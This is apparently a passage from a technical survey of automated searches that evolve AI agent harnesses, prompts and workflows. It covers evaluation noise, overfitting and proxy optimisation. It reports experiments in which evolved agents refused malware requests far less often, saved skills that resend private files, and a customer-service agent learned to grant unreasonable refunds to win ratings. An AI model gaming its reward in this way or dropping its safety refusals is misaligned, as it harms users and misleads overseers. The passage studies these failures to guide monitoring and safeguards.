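A second baseline, sequential conditioned sampling from *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), gives the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. If a search beats independent sampling but only ties with this baseline, the model benefited from seeing earlier code, and using scores to choose which programs to show added little.

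Some tasks do seem to need the search. The system in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) designs what a learning robot or game player observes and what earns it a reward. On the harder of two grid-world tasks, players trained with the evolved design succeeded 76% of the time, while those trained with 30 independently sampled designs averaged 0.8%. Even the best of the 30 fell far short of the evolved design on all four tasks tested. This shows that good designs are rare among samples, but 30 is far fewer than the 8,000 attempts per task that Oved and colleagues drew, so it remains unclear how well sampling would do with a budget equal to the search's.

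When scores are noisy, selection inflates the best score more for a baseline with five times as many candidates. The comparison should therefore use both winners' scores on new tasks, not their scores from the search.

### Searches that adapt to a single game

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. To score an agent on a level, the benchmark divides the number of actions a human took by the number the agent took and squares the result, with a cap slightly above human performance. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person therefore gets a quarter of the person's score. They compared a fixed harness with harness scaling, in which the agent could write notes, tools and instructions for itself while it played. Each agent had up to 2,000 actions per game.

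| Model | Fixed harness | Notes only | Notes, tools and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

*Average score on the 25 public games.*

The full version improved on the fixed harness by about 80% with both models. With Opus, the score rose on 19 games and fell on 4, and the average gain of 34 points is about five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

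Being able to write tools helped GPT-5.6 Terra in a game that requires matching small symbols that may be rotated or reflected. The model misread the symbols, and when it could only keep notes, it was still trying combinations on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one to extract each symbol's pixels and another to compare symbols in all eight orientations, then finished the whole game in 256 actions.

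Succeeding at one particular task is a different aim from finding a reusable design. If a firm wants a harness for all its future tasks, the search tasks are only a sample, and a fact that helps with just one of them inflates the score. But someone who wants to win one particular game has no other cases to generalise to, so the search should find facts about that game. On Terminal-Bench, harness scaling produced edits such as a note of the exact software version to install for one task. That note would be overfitting in a general harness, but here the aim was to solve that one task, and the note helped. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a harness adapted to one game helps with another, so their result on games is not evidence that it does.

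On ARC-AGI-3, the two methods had equal budgets only in game actions. Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times, and neither counts towards the limit or the score, so the improvement may have used more tokens. On EdgeBench, where agents write programs that play games such as NetHack, both methods had 12 hours, including the time spent editing the harness. The gain was 13.3% with Opus and 8.5% with GPT-5.4, or about 11% on average. This result is much less secure, because scores rose in only seven of ten combinations of game and model, and two of those accounted for about 60% of the total gain.

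The team chose models that left room for improvement. The developers of VISTA, the harness that the ARC-AGI-3 agents started from, report perfect scores on all 25 public games with the newer Claude Opus 5.0. A search worth running with one model may therefore produce no gain with the next.

### Measuring the winner again

A gain on fresh tasks may still be noise, because an agent built on a language model performs differently each time. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Trace Evolution Bench* by scoring an unchanged agent four times on the same 40 coding tasks in each of three runs. With DeepSeek v4 Pro, the best and worst scores differed by 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 points. On 40 office tasks, the unchanged agent's last score was 10, 7.5 and 15 points above its first. A team that measured once before a search and once after could have mistaken any of these differences for an improvement.

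They then let three methods revise the agent's instructions or stored advice over three rounds, using 80 separate tasks. A revision survived only if success on another 20 tasks did not fall. To judge the final agent, they took its gain since the start, subtracted the unchanged agent's gain in the same run, and asked whether the result exceeded the range of the unchanged agent's four scores:

*gain of revised agent − gain of unchanged agent > highest − lowest score of unchanged agent*.

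With DeepSeek, seven of the nine combinations of method and run passed this test on coding. With GLM and MiniMax, only three of 18 passed, and another three were unusable because the starting scores were too far apart. No method passed in every run with every model. On the office and manufacturing tasks, no combination passed with DeepSeek.

The seven passes are weaker evidence than they appear because, on the coding tasks, the unchanged DeepSeek agent happened to end each run below where it began. In the first run it fell by 7.5 points and its range was also 7.5, so a revised agent needed only a gain above zero to pass. In the other two runs, a revised agent needed a gain above 2.5 points. Only three of the revised agents' nine gains exceed the range on their own. The average gain was 4.4 points.

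Subtracting the unchanged agent's gain makes sense if something affected both agents, such as a change to the hosted model. If the drop was random, the subtraction adds noise. Scoring both agents several times, alternating between them, deals with both possibilities. The ranges above imply that the score from one pass has a standard deviation of about 4 points. The difference between two single passes then has a standard error of about 5.7 points, which falls to 2.8 if each agent's score is averaged over four passes. Repeated passes don't reduce the error from the choice of the 40 tasks.

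Another kind of repetition tests the search. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments from EvoTrace runs, mostly ones when a search had found a new best program, and gave the model the same prompt ten more times. The resulting programs nearly always ran, almost never matched the original, and typically scored 0.76 times as much. The researchers conclude that the prompt makes the gain broadly reproducible. The 0.76 figure doesn't quite establish this, because it is a share of the original program's score, not of its improvement over its parent. If the parent already scored 0.9 times as much as the original, a typical replay would be worse than the parent. We should also expect replays to score somewhat lower, since the search kept the original reply because it scored well. Comparing the replays with the parent's score would give a clearer answer.

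### Finding out what changed

The winner usually descends from the starting program in only a few steps. In EvoTrace, it typically took four steps for contest programs and six for mathematical ones, in searches of 100 rounds. An auditor can therefore rescore every ancestor on fresh cases to find the step where the real gain appeared. The auditor can also remove an edit from the winner and rescore the program, since an edit that once raised the score may no longer matter.

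Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort all the edits into nine types, and on a sample of 200 its labels agreed substantially with a person's. Changes to numerical settings were the most common type, but the types most often followed by a higher score were rarer. An edit that added or removed an outside software library had 3.6 times the odds of an improvement, and one that replaced a core part of the algorithm had about 1.6 times. These are associations, and the library edits may have occurred mainly in programs that still had plenty of room to improve.

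The searches also often added back code that they had already deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines repeated lines that an ancestor had deleted, usually about five rounds earlier, and the share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. According to an appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers and changes to comments or spacing, although the paper's main text describes the lines as identical to the deleted ones. Some growth is expected because deleted lines accumulate over a run, and restoring a line can be the right way to undo a bad edit. Still, a high share is an easily computed warning that a run is repeating earlier work and that more rounds may be wasted.

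The researchers directly tested whether the search was needed for numerical settings. They applied *Bayesian optimisation*, a standard method that picks each new trial from a statistical model of the earlier ones, to 36 programs from the middle of runs. A language model first identified up to eight adjustable numbers in the program, such as a step size or a cooling rate. The optimiser then tried 24 combinations of these numbers without changing the rest of the code.

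Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. The paper compares 15 of them with the best program from the whole run, and in 13 cases the tuned version was at least as good. In one Heilbronn run, 100 rounds of search had reached a score of 0.521, and a program from the middle of the run scored 0.886 after tuning.

This is good evidence that tuning could replace the later rounds of many mathematical searches. The paper doesn't explain why it reports only 15 of the 36 comparisons with the final best, so "13 of 15" may not be typical. The result also provides little evidence about the early rounds, because the search had already written the structure that the optimiser tuned. Tuning the starting program with as many scorings as the whole run used would test whether any search was needed. If the test cases are noisy, the tuned program would also need checking on new tasks, because its 24 trials are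 themselves a small search.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The harness searches on Terminal-Bench produced no measurable gain on new tasks, and many of the contest programs got worse on private cases. But Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting when agents did ordinary research on eight datasets, and short descriptions reproduced most of the agents' gains. AIRA2 also kept improving on test data once its scoring was consistent.

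The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. The studies of training pipelines mainly tested whether a score drops on fresh cases, while the Terminal-Bench study tested whether the evolved harness beats the starting one on such cases. If the search finds nothing useful, the evolved harness can fail that test without any overfitting, which is probably what happened on Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line is enough for most of the tasks a model can solve, and that the rest depend on the model's reasoning. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the fact that some hard tasks stayed unsolved whichever harness was used.

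Another likely reason is the size of the search set. Bertran and colleagues used search sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples, while the Terminal-Bench search had 45 tasks. The theory predicts more overfitting on small sets, and the Kaggle results are consistent with that. None of the harness studies varied the number of search tasks while keeping everything else fixed, so this explanation is still an inference for harnesses.

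Researchers have tested more directly how the information available to the proposer affects overfitting. But when Bertran and colleagues deliberately provoked overfitting, giving the agents the search cases was only one of several changes they made, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of access. In harness searches, the proposer normally reads full records of its attempts at each task, so it sees more than a score but less than the answers.

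It also matters whether the search targets one task or many, and Terminal-Bench partly tests this. Without unit tests, a separate harness for each task scored 71.8% and a shared one 67.4%, with the same models, tasks and starting point. This suggests that adapting to one task is easier than finding a design that suits all of them. The much larger gains on games can't confirm this, because the games also had newer models, better starting harnesses, more detailed feedback and more room to improve.

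A more decisive experiment would evolve harnesses on 50, 500 and 5,000 tasks from one source, with the same feedback and token budget, and score each winner on the same few thousand new tasks. If the gain on new tasks grew with the size of the search set, the main problem would be too few search tasks. If the gain stayed near zero at all three sizes, the harness probably makes little difference on those tasks.

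## Goals the score leaves out

A gain can hold up on new tasks and depend on the search, yet still worsen something the user cares about. The customer-service score from the earlier sections includes accuracy, economy and safety, but not politeness, so politeness has no effect on which candidates survive. It will often fall rather than drift at random, because polite wording takes up room in the prompt that the search can use to raise accuracy.

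### How a search uses up what it does not measure

Suppose the author of a prompt divides a fixed 12 units of text among instructions for accuracy (*a*), safety (*b*) and politeness (*c*). The first few instructions on a subject help more than later ones, so let the agent's value be √*a* + √*b* + √*c*. The value is highest when each subject gets 4 units, which gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

A search that optimises only √*a* + √*b* can keep raising this score by taking text from politeness until *a* = *b* = 6 and *c* = 0. The score rises from 4 to 4.90, while the true value falls from 6 to 4.90.

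If the starting design spends too much on politeness, the true value rises before it falls.

| Accuracy (*a*) | Safety (*b*) | Politeness (*c*) | Score (√*a* + √*b*) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 3.16 | 5.81 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

A user who checked early in this run would see the score and the true value rise together, and might reasonably let the search continue. The last step lowers the true value the most, by 0.79, while raising the score by 0.21.

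### The general result and its conditions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, a person's utility rises with each of *L* attributes of the world. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a constraint limits how high the attributes can be together. The person can include only some of them in a proxy score. An optimiser then raises the proxy step by step until it gets as close to its maximum as the constraint allows.

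Under two conditions, optimising any such proxy will eventually bring utility down to any level one cares to name, however low:

1. For every level of utility *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who moves far enough in any direction reaches a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*.
2. At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

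When the first condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained by increasing it, per unit of the constraint used up. The first condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, if utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if each further unit of an attribute uses up at least some fixed minimum amount of the constraint.

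In the prompt example, politeness instructions cannot go below zero, so the loss cannot exceed 1.10. If the true value were ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c* instead, the loss would have no limit, because ln *c* falls indefinitely as *c* approaches zero. Starting from equal shares, the score could rise only from 2.77 to 3.58.

Choosing different attributes for the proxy does not avoid the problem. The paper's example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is very hard to measure. The two researchers tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and in every case the person was eventually worse off than at the start.

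The theorem gives no timetable, however. A search of 100 rounds may stop while the true value is still rising.

### When the argument fails

The argument applies only if the attributes share a limited resource or some other constraint forces trade-offs between them. Many early improvements in a design search don't require such trade-offs. When GRAFT's agents learned to return answers in the format that the scorer accepted, accuracy rose and nothing else had to get worse. A design with many easily fixed faults like this can improve on every measure at once. Trade-offs begin when the easy repairs run out, so the risk to unmeasured qualities is probably greatest late in a run, when the gains in the score are also smallest.

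It also fails when an unmeasured quality improves along with a measured one. Suppose that clear safety instructions also make the agent more polite, so that *c* always equals *b* and uses no text of its own. A prompt with *a* = *b* = 4 then has a true value of 6 and leaves 4 units of text unused. Optimising √*a* + √*b* gives *a* = *b* = 6, which raises politeness from 4 to 6 and the true value to 7.35. The best possible value is 7.75, with more text on safety, so omitting politeness from the score still leads to a worse prompt.

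A user can't assume that two correlated measures will stay correlated during a search. Helpful replies and customer satisfaction may be correlated among ordinary agents, but a search can find an unusual agent that satisfies customers by refunding anyone who asks.

### A coding search that weakened refusals

In an experiment with AFlow, the tree search for workflows, a quality that the score did not measure fell sharply. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran AFlow for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The search started from a one-step workflow that wrote an answer. They then tested the workflow with the best HumanEval score on 160 requests for malicious software, such as viruses and ransomware.

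| | Starting workflow | Evolved workflow | Evolved, with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

*A judging model, GPT-4o, assessed the replies.*

The evolved workflow looked harmless. It wrote three answers independently, and an "ensemble" step then chose among them. Shao and colleagues attribute the change to this step's tendency to choose the more detailed answer, which helps with ordinary programming problems but selects the more dangerous program when the request is malicious. In their example, the step chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

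The ensemble step may be another reason the workflow refused only 5.6% of the time. If that step took any program over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, that would happen 4.8% of the time, close to the observed rate. But the test used a low-randomness setting, so three attempts at the same request were probably too similar to be independent. Changes to the instructions for writing answers may also have contributed.

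Accuracy and refusals conflict here because a rule that always chooses a full program can never choose a refusal, unlike in the prompt example, where they share a fixed budget. HumanEval has no malicious requests, so refusing never raised a candidate's score, and nothing in the search penalized such a rule.

The fall from 58 refusals to 9 is far too large to be explained by which 160 requests were tested, so this workflow was less safe than the one it replaced. The paper reports no repeated searches for this test, so how often AFlow would produce such a workflow is unknown. The paper also does not compare the workflow with a hand-written one that makes three attempts and selects one. If the hand-written workflow did as badly, the danger would come from this common design rather than from automated search in particular.

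The starting model already helped with more than half of the malicious requests, but starting with a more cautious model may not reduce the effect. In another of the paper's tests, a coding agent built on the larger Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of the same requests at first. After it had gathered written lessons from three rounds of work on 50 software problems, it refused 54.4%. The new prompt also told the agent to learn from its earlier successes, which may account for some of the fall.

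### Saved skills that repeat earlier harm

Some agents improve by saving procedures that worked, known as *skills*, and reusing them on later tasks. An agent can save a procedure because it completed a task, even though one of its steps is harmful. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sends out the files again.

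To test for this, they built 525 tasks in 25 series of 21. Each series alternates three groups of malicious tasks with three groups of related harmless ones, then ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the saved skills carry over between tasks, so any lasting change must come through them. The team tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for updating skills, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7.

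All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills. In the new session, 19 retrieved such a skill and 15 did harm (14 according to a second judging model). Updating skills improved agents' performance on the harmless tasks in 15 combinations and raised the success rate of malicious tasks in 17. A search that ranked these methods by usefulness would therefore often have chosen a more dangerous agent.

Skill updating mainly preserved harm that a user had introduced, so the cause differs from that in the AFlow experiment, where all the problems were harmless. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, and usefulness changed little. In a test with two of the combinations, harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. This rise suggests that a few malicious tasks are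 enough to increase harm, but its size is uncertain because the 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% in the other test.

Their protection, SafeEvolve, has one model look for unsafe passages in each new skill and another delete them. It also ranks skills by estimated usefulness minus risk and retires those that lead to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts an edited skill only if it still works on a small set of harmless tasks. The team compared both versions with other protections on the agent OpenClaw, using two updating methods. The reported percentages correspond to these counts out of 150 tasks in the new session.

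| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Did harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 32 | 80 |
| Usefulness signals only | 46 | 12 | 108 |
| SecureClaw | 37 | 7 | 90 |
| ClawKeeper | 38 | 11 | 89 |
| SafeEvolve | 13 | 6 | 61 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 17 | 8 | 78 |

SafeEvolve cut the rate of harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of completed tasks also fell from 53.3% to 40.7%, a loss of 12.7 points. The paper's abstract reports a loss of only 0.4 points, but that figure is for tasks during the learning period. The 12.7-point loss matters more to a user who keeps the skills for later work.

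SafeEvolve-UP lost only 1.3 points, but SecureClaw, an existing set of rule-based checks, did slightly less harm and completed 12 more tasks. The "usefulness signals only" version worked the same way as SafeEvolve but had no information about safety, and it still prevented 20 of the 32 harmful outcomes while completing far more tasks. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is that agents retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which could matter over more than three tasks.

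### The cost of finding and running the design

A search that scores only accuracy also leaves out cost, even though cost is easier to measure than safety. An agent can often gain accuracy by making more model calls, so the search can favor agents that cost more to run. The candidates' scores also don't include the cost of the search itself.

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, compared designed agents with hand-written ones by their cost per correct answer. Let *K* be the cost of the search. Let the starting agent cost *c₀* per question and answer a share *p₀* correctly, and let the winner cost *c₁* and answer *p₁* correctly. After *n* questions, the winner has cost less per correct answer if

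*n > K / (c₀·p₁/p₀ − c₁)*,

provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive. If it is zero or negative, the winner costs at least as much per correct answer even without the cost of the search, and no number of questions will pay for it.

In an invented example, a search costs $300 and raises an agent's accuracy from 60% to 70%. The starting agent costs 1 cent per question. Measured by cost per correct answer, the search pays for itself after 180,000 questions if the winning agent also costs 1 cent per question, and after 450,000 if it costs 1.1 cents. At 1.2 cents, the search never pays for itself, because each correct answer costs more than it did with the starting agent.

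The real searches covered four sets of questions, with three runs on each. On DROP, a reading test, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best designs paid off after about 15,000 questions. On MGSM and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the designs never paid off. The MGSM result is more surprising because the best design method raised test accuracy from 38.4% to 53.5%, but the designed agents cost so much to run that even this gain did not lower the cost per correct answer.

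On DROP and MMLU, the method that paid off showed the proposing model only the seven hand-written starting agents, not its own earlier designs. This is in effect independent sampling, the baseline from the previous section. Showing the model the best designs so far gave slightly better scores during the search (60.3% against 60.0% on average) but not on the test (55.2% against 55.9%), and the resulting agents cost more.

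Cost per correct answer also leaves out the value of avoiding errors. A hospital might pay three times as much per question for 15 more correct answers in every hundred, and no number of cheap answers from the weaker agent would replace them. El and colleagues say their analysis best suits tasks where users can check answers reliably, since they can then discard the wrong ones. Model prices also change quickly, so a firm should use its own figures in the formula.

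### Capacity for further improvement

When agents edit their own code, each candidate is a possible final product and can also write the next version, which takes a different ability. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between an agent's score on coding benchmarks and its potential for self-improvement. Earlier systems of this kind, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, favoured high scorers as parents because they assumed that agents with higher scores would also be better at improving themselves.

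Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks and its three children solve 48%, 50% and 49%, while agent B solves 45% and its children solve 47%, 52% and 55%. A search that chooses parents by their own scores will favour A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a measure that combines the scores of an agent's descendants, which favours B here. It produced better agents than earlier self-improvement methods on two coding benchmarks, with less computing time.

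*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) explains that the name refers to the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Wang, Piękos and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of their measure would be enough to simulate such a machine. A real search has to estimate that value from the few descendants an agent has so far, and a new agent has none.

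This omission matters only to a user who will continue the search, since someone who wants one agent to deploy can ignore its descendants. The measure also consists entirely of benchmark scores, so if the benchmark leaves out refusals or running costs, the descendants' scores do too.

### Three remedies from the theory

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine ways to prevent the loss. One is to forbid any change in the attributes that the proxy omits. If politeness must keep its 4 units of text, a search that starts from *a* = 1 and *b* = 7 can't lower the true value, and it can raise it from 5.65 to 6 by moving to equal shares. But the same rule blocks useful trades. A prompt with 10 units on politeness would have to keep all 10, although cutting them to 4 would improve it. Applying the rule also requires knowing which attributes the proxy omits.

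Another option is to revise the proxy during the run. At each pause, the person names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the optimiser trades only between those two. Starting from shares of 1 for accuracy, 1 for safety and 10 for politeness, it would first balance accuracy against politeness. The shares become 5.5, 1 and 5.5, with a value of 5.69. Balancing safety against accuracy then changes the shares to 3.25, 3.25 and 5.5 and raises the value to 5.95, and further rounds approach 6. This method reaches the best possible outcome under the paper's assumptions, but the person has to judge the worth of every attribute at each pause, including those that are hard to measure.

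The last remedy is to switch the optimiser off before it starts. This is the only way to guarantee no loss if the optimiser may waste resources, for example by sacrificing a lot of politeness for a tiny gain in accuracy. More useful guarantees require an optimiser that wastes nothing and makes changes slowly relative to how often the person checks it.

In a design search, these remedies become gates that stop other measures from falling, pauses for people to revise the score, and rules for ending the run. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a self-improving system, AIDE², that has a gate of this general kind. AIDE² keeps a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation. A gate protects only what its evaluation covers. Adding a sentence to a prompt is easier but less effective. The safety instruction, for example, had only a small effect on the AFlow workflow.

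### Watching other measures during the run

A user can't put every concern into the score, but can record many of them without optimising for them. For the customer-service agent, these might include reply length, the share of customers who write again, the amount refunded, the cost per conversation and the share of malicious requests refused. A good way to choose these measures is to ask what could get worse as a result of raising the score. Measuring them only on each new best candidate limits the extra evaluation needed, and the user should keep the results out of the proposing model's input.

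Checks need to be frequent because damage can come suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that stored its experiences, and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and then began treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings. By contrast, when models trained themselves on problems they had written, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A single test at the end would have found both problems, but not when they began or which earlier version was still sound.

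A stopping rule has to allow for noise. Suppose the user tests each candidate on 160 malicious requests, and successive candidates behave differently on 20% of them. The change in the refusal rate then has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the user stops whenever the rate falls by at least two standard errors, a run with 20 independent checks and no real change has about a 37% chance of a false alarm. Raising the threshold to three standard errors cuts that chance to under 3%, but the user then continues after any measured fall of less than 10.6 points. The three-standard-error rule would have caught the 30.7-point fall in the AFlow workflow, but would probably have missed a 5-point fall. To detect smaller falls, the user needs more test requests.

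The rule should also say what happens next, such as returning to the last sound candidate, adding a gate or rewriting the score. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a log of every change, a tested way to restore earlier versions and human approval for risky actions. This is sensible engineering advice, but they did not test how much harm it prevents.

Human review can find problems that nobody thought to measure. Reviewers should see what the design does as well as its code, since the code of the AFlow workflow would have shown them only three attempts and a selection step. They should also see cases unlike those in the search, because a reviewer who read only the workflow's answers to programming problems would have found nothing wrong. Small samples miss rare faults. If reviewers find no problem in 60 randomly chosen replies, the true rate of faulty replies could still be almost 5%.

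### When a watched measure starts choosing the winner

A watched measure gives independent evidence only if it does not influence which design the user keeps. Suppose a firm runs the same search ten times, and every winner has a true refusal rate of 80% on malicious requests. If the firm measures each winner on 160 requests, with independent errors, and keeps the run with the highest refusal rate, selection inflation raises the reported rate by about 4.9 points on average, to nearly 85%.

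Besides rewarding chance, choosing among runs by a test can favour agents that benefit from flaws in the test. If the test counts a reply as a refusal when it contains the words "I can't help with that", the firm may pick an agent that writes those words and then helps anyway, even though no run was optimised for that behaviour. Using the measure to choose makes it part of the objective, with the same faults as any other proxy.

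A test can become part of the search without any formal rule. If a team discards each run in which refusals fall, changes the prompt and tries again, it is running a search by hand with the refusal test as its scorer. The team may still think of the test as an outside check because the program never had access to it.

Watched measures are still worth using to make decisions. If the firm ignored a fall in refusals just to keep that measure independent, there would be no point in watching it. The firm only needs a held-out test of refusals for its final claim, as it does for accuracy. That test should include other kinds of malicious requests and have people judge some of the replies.
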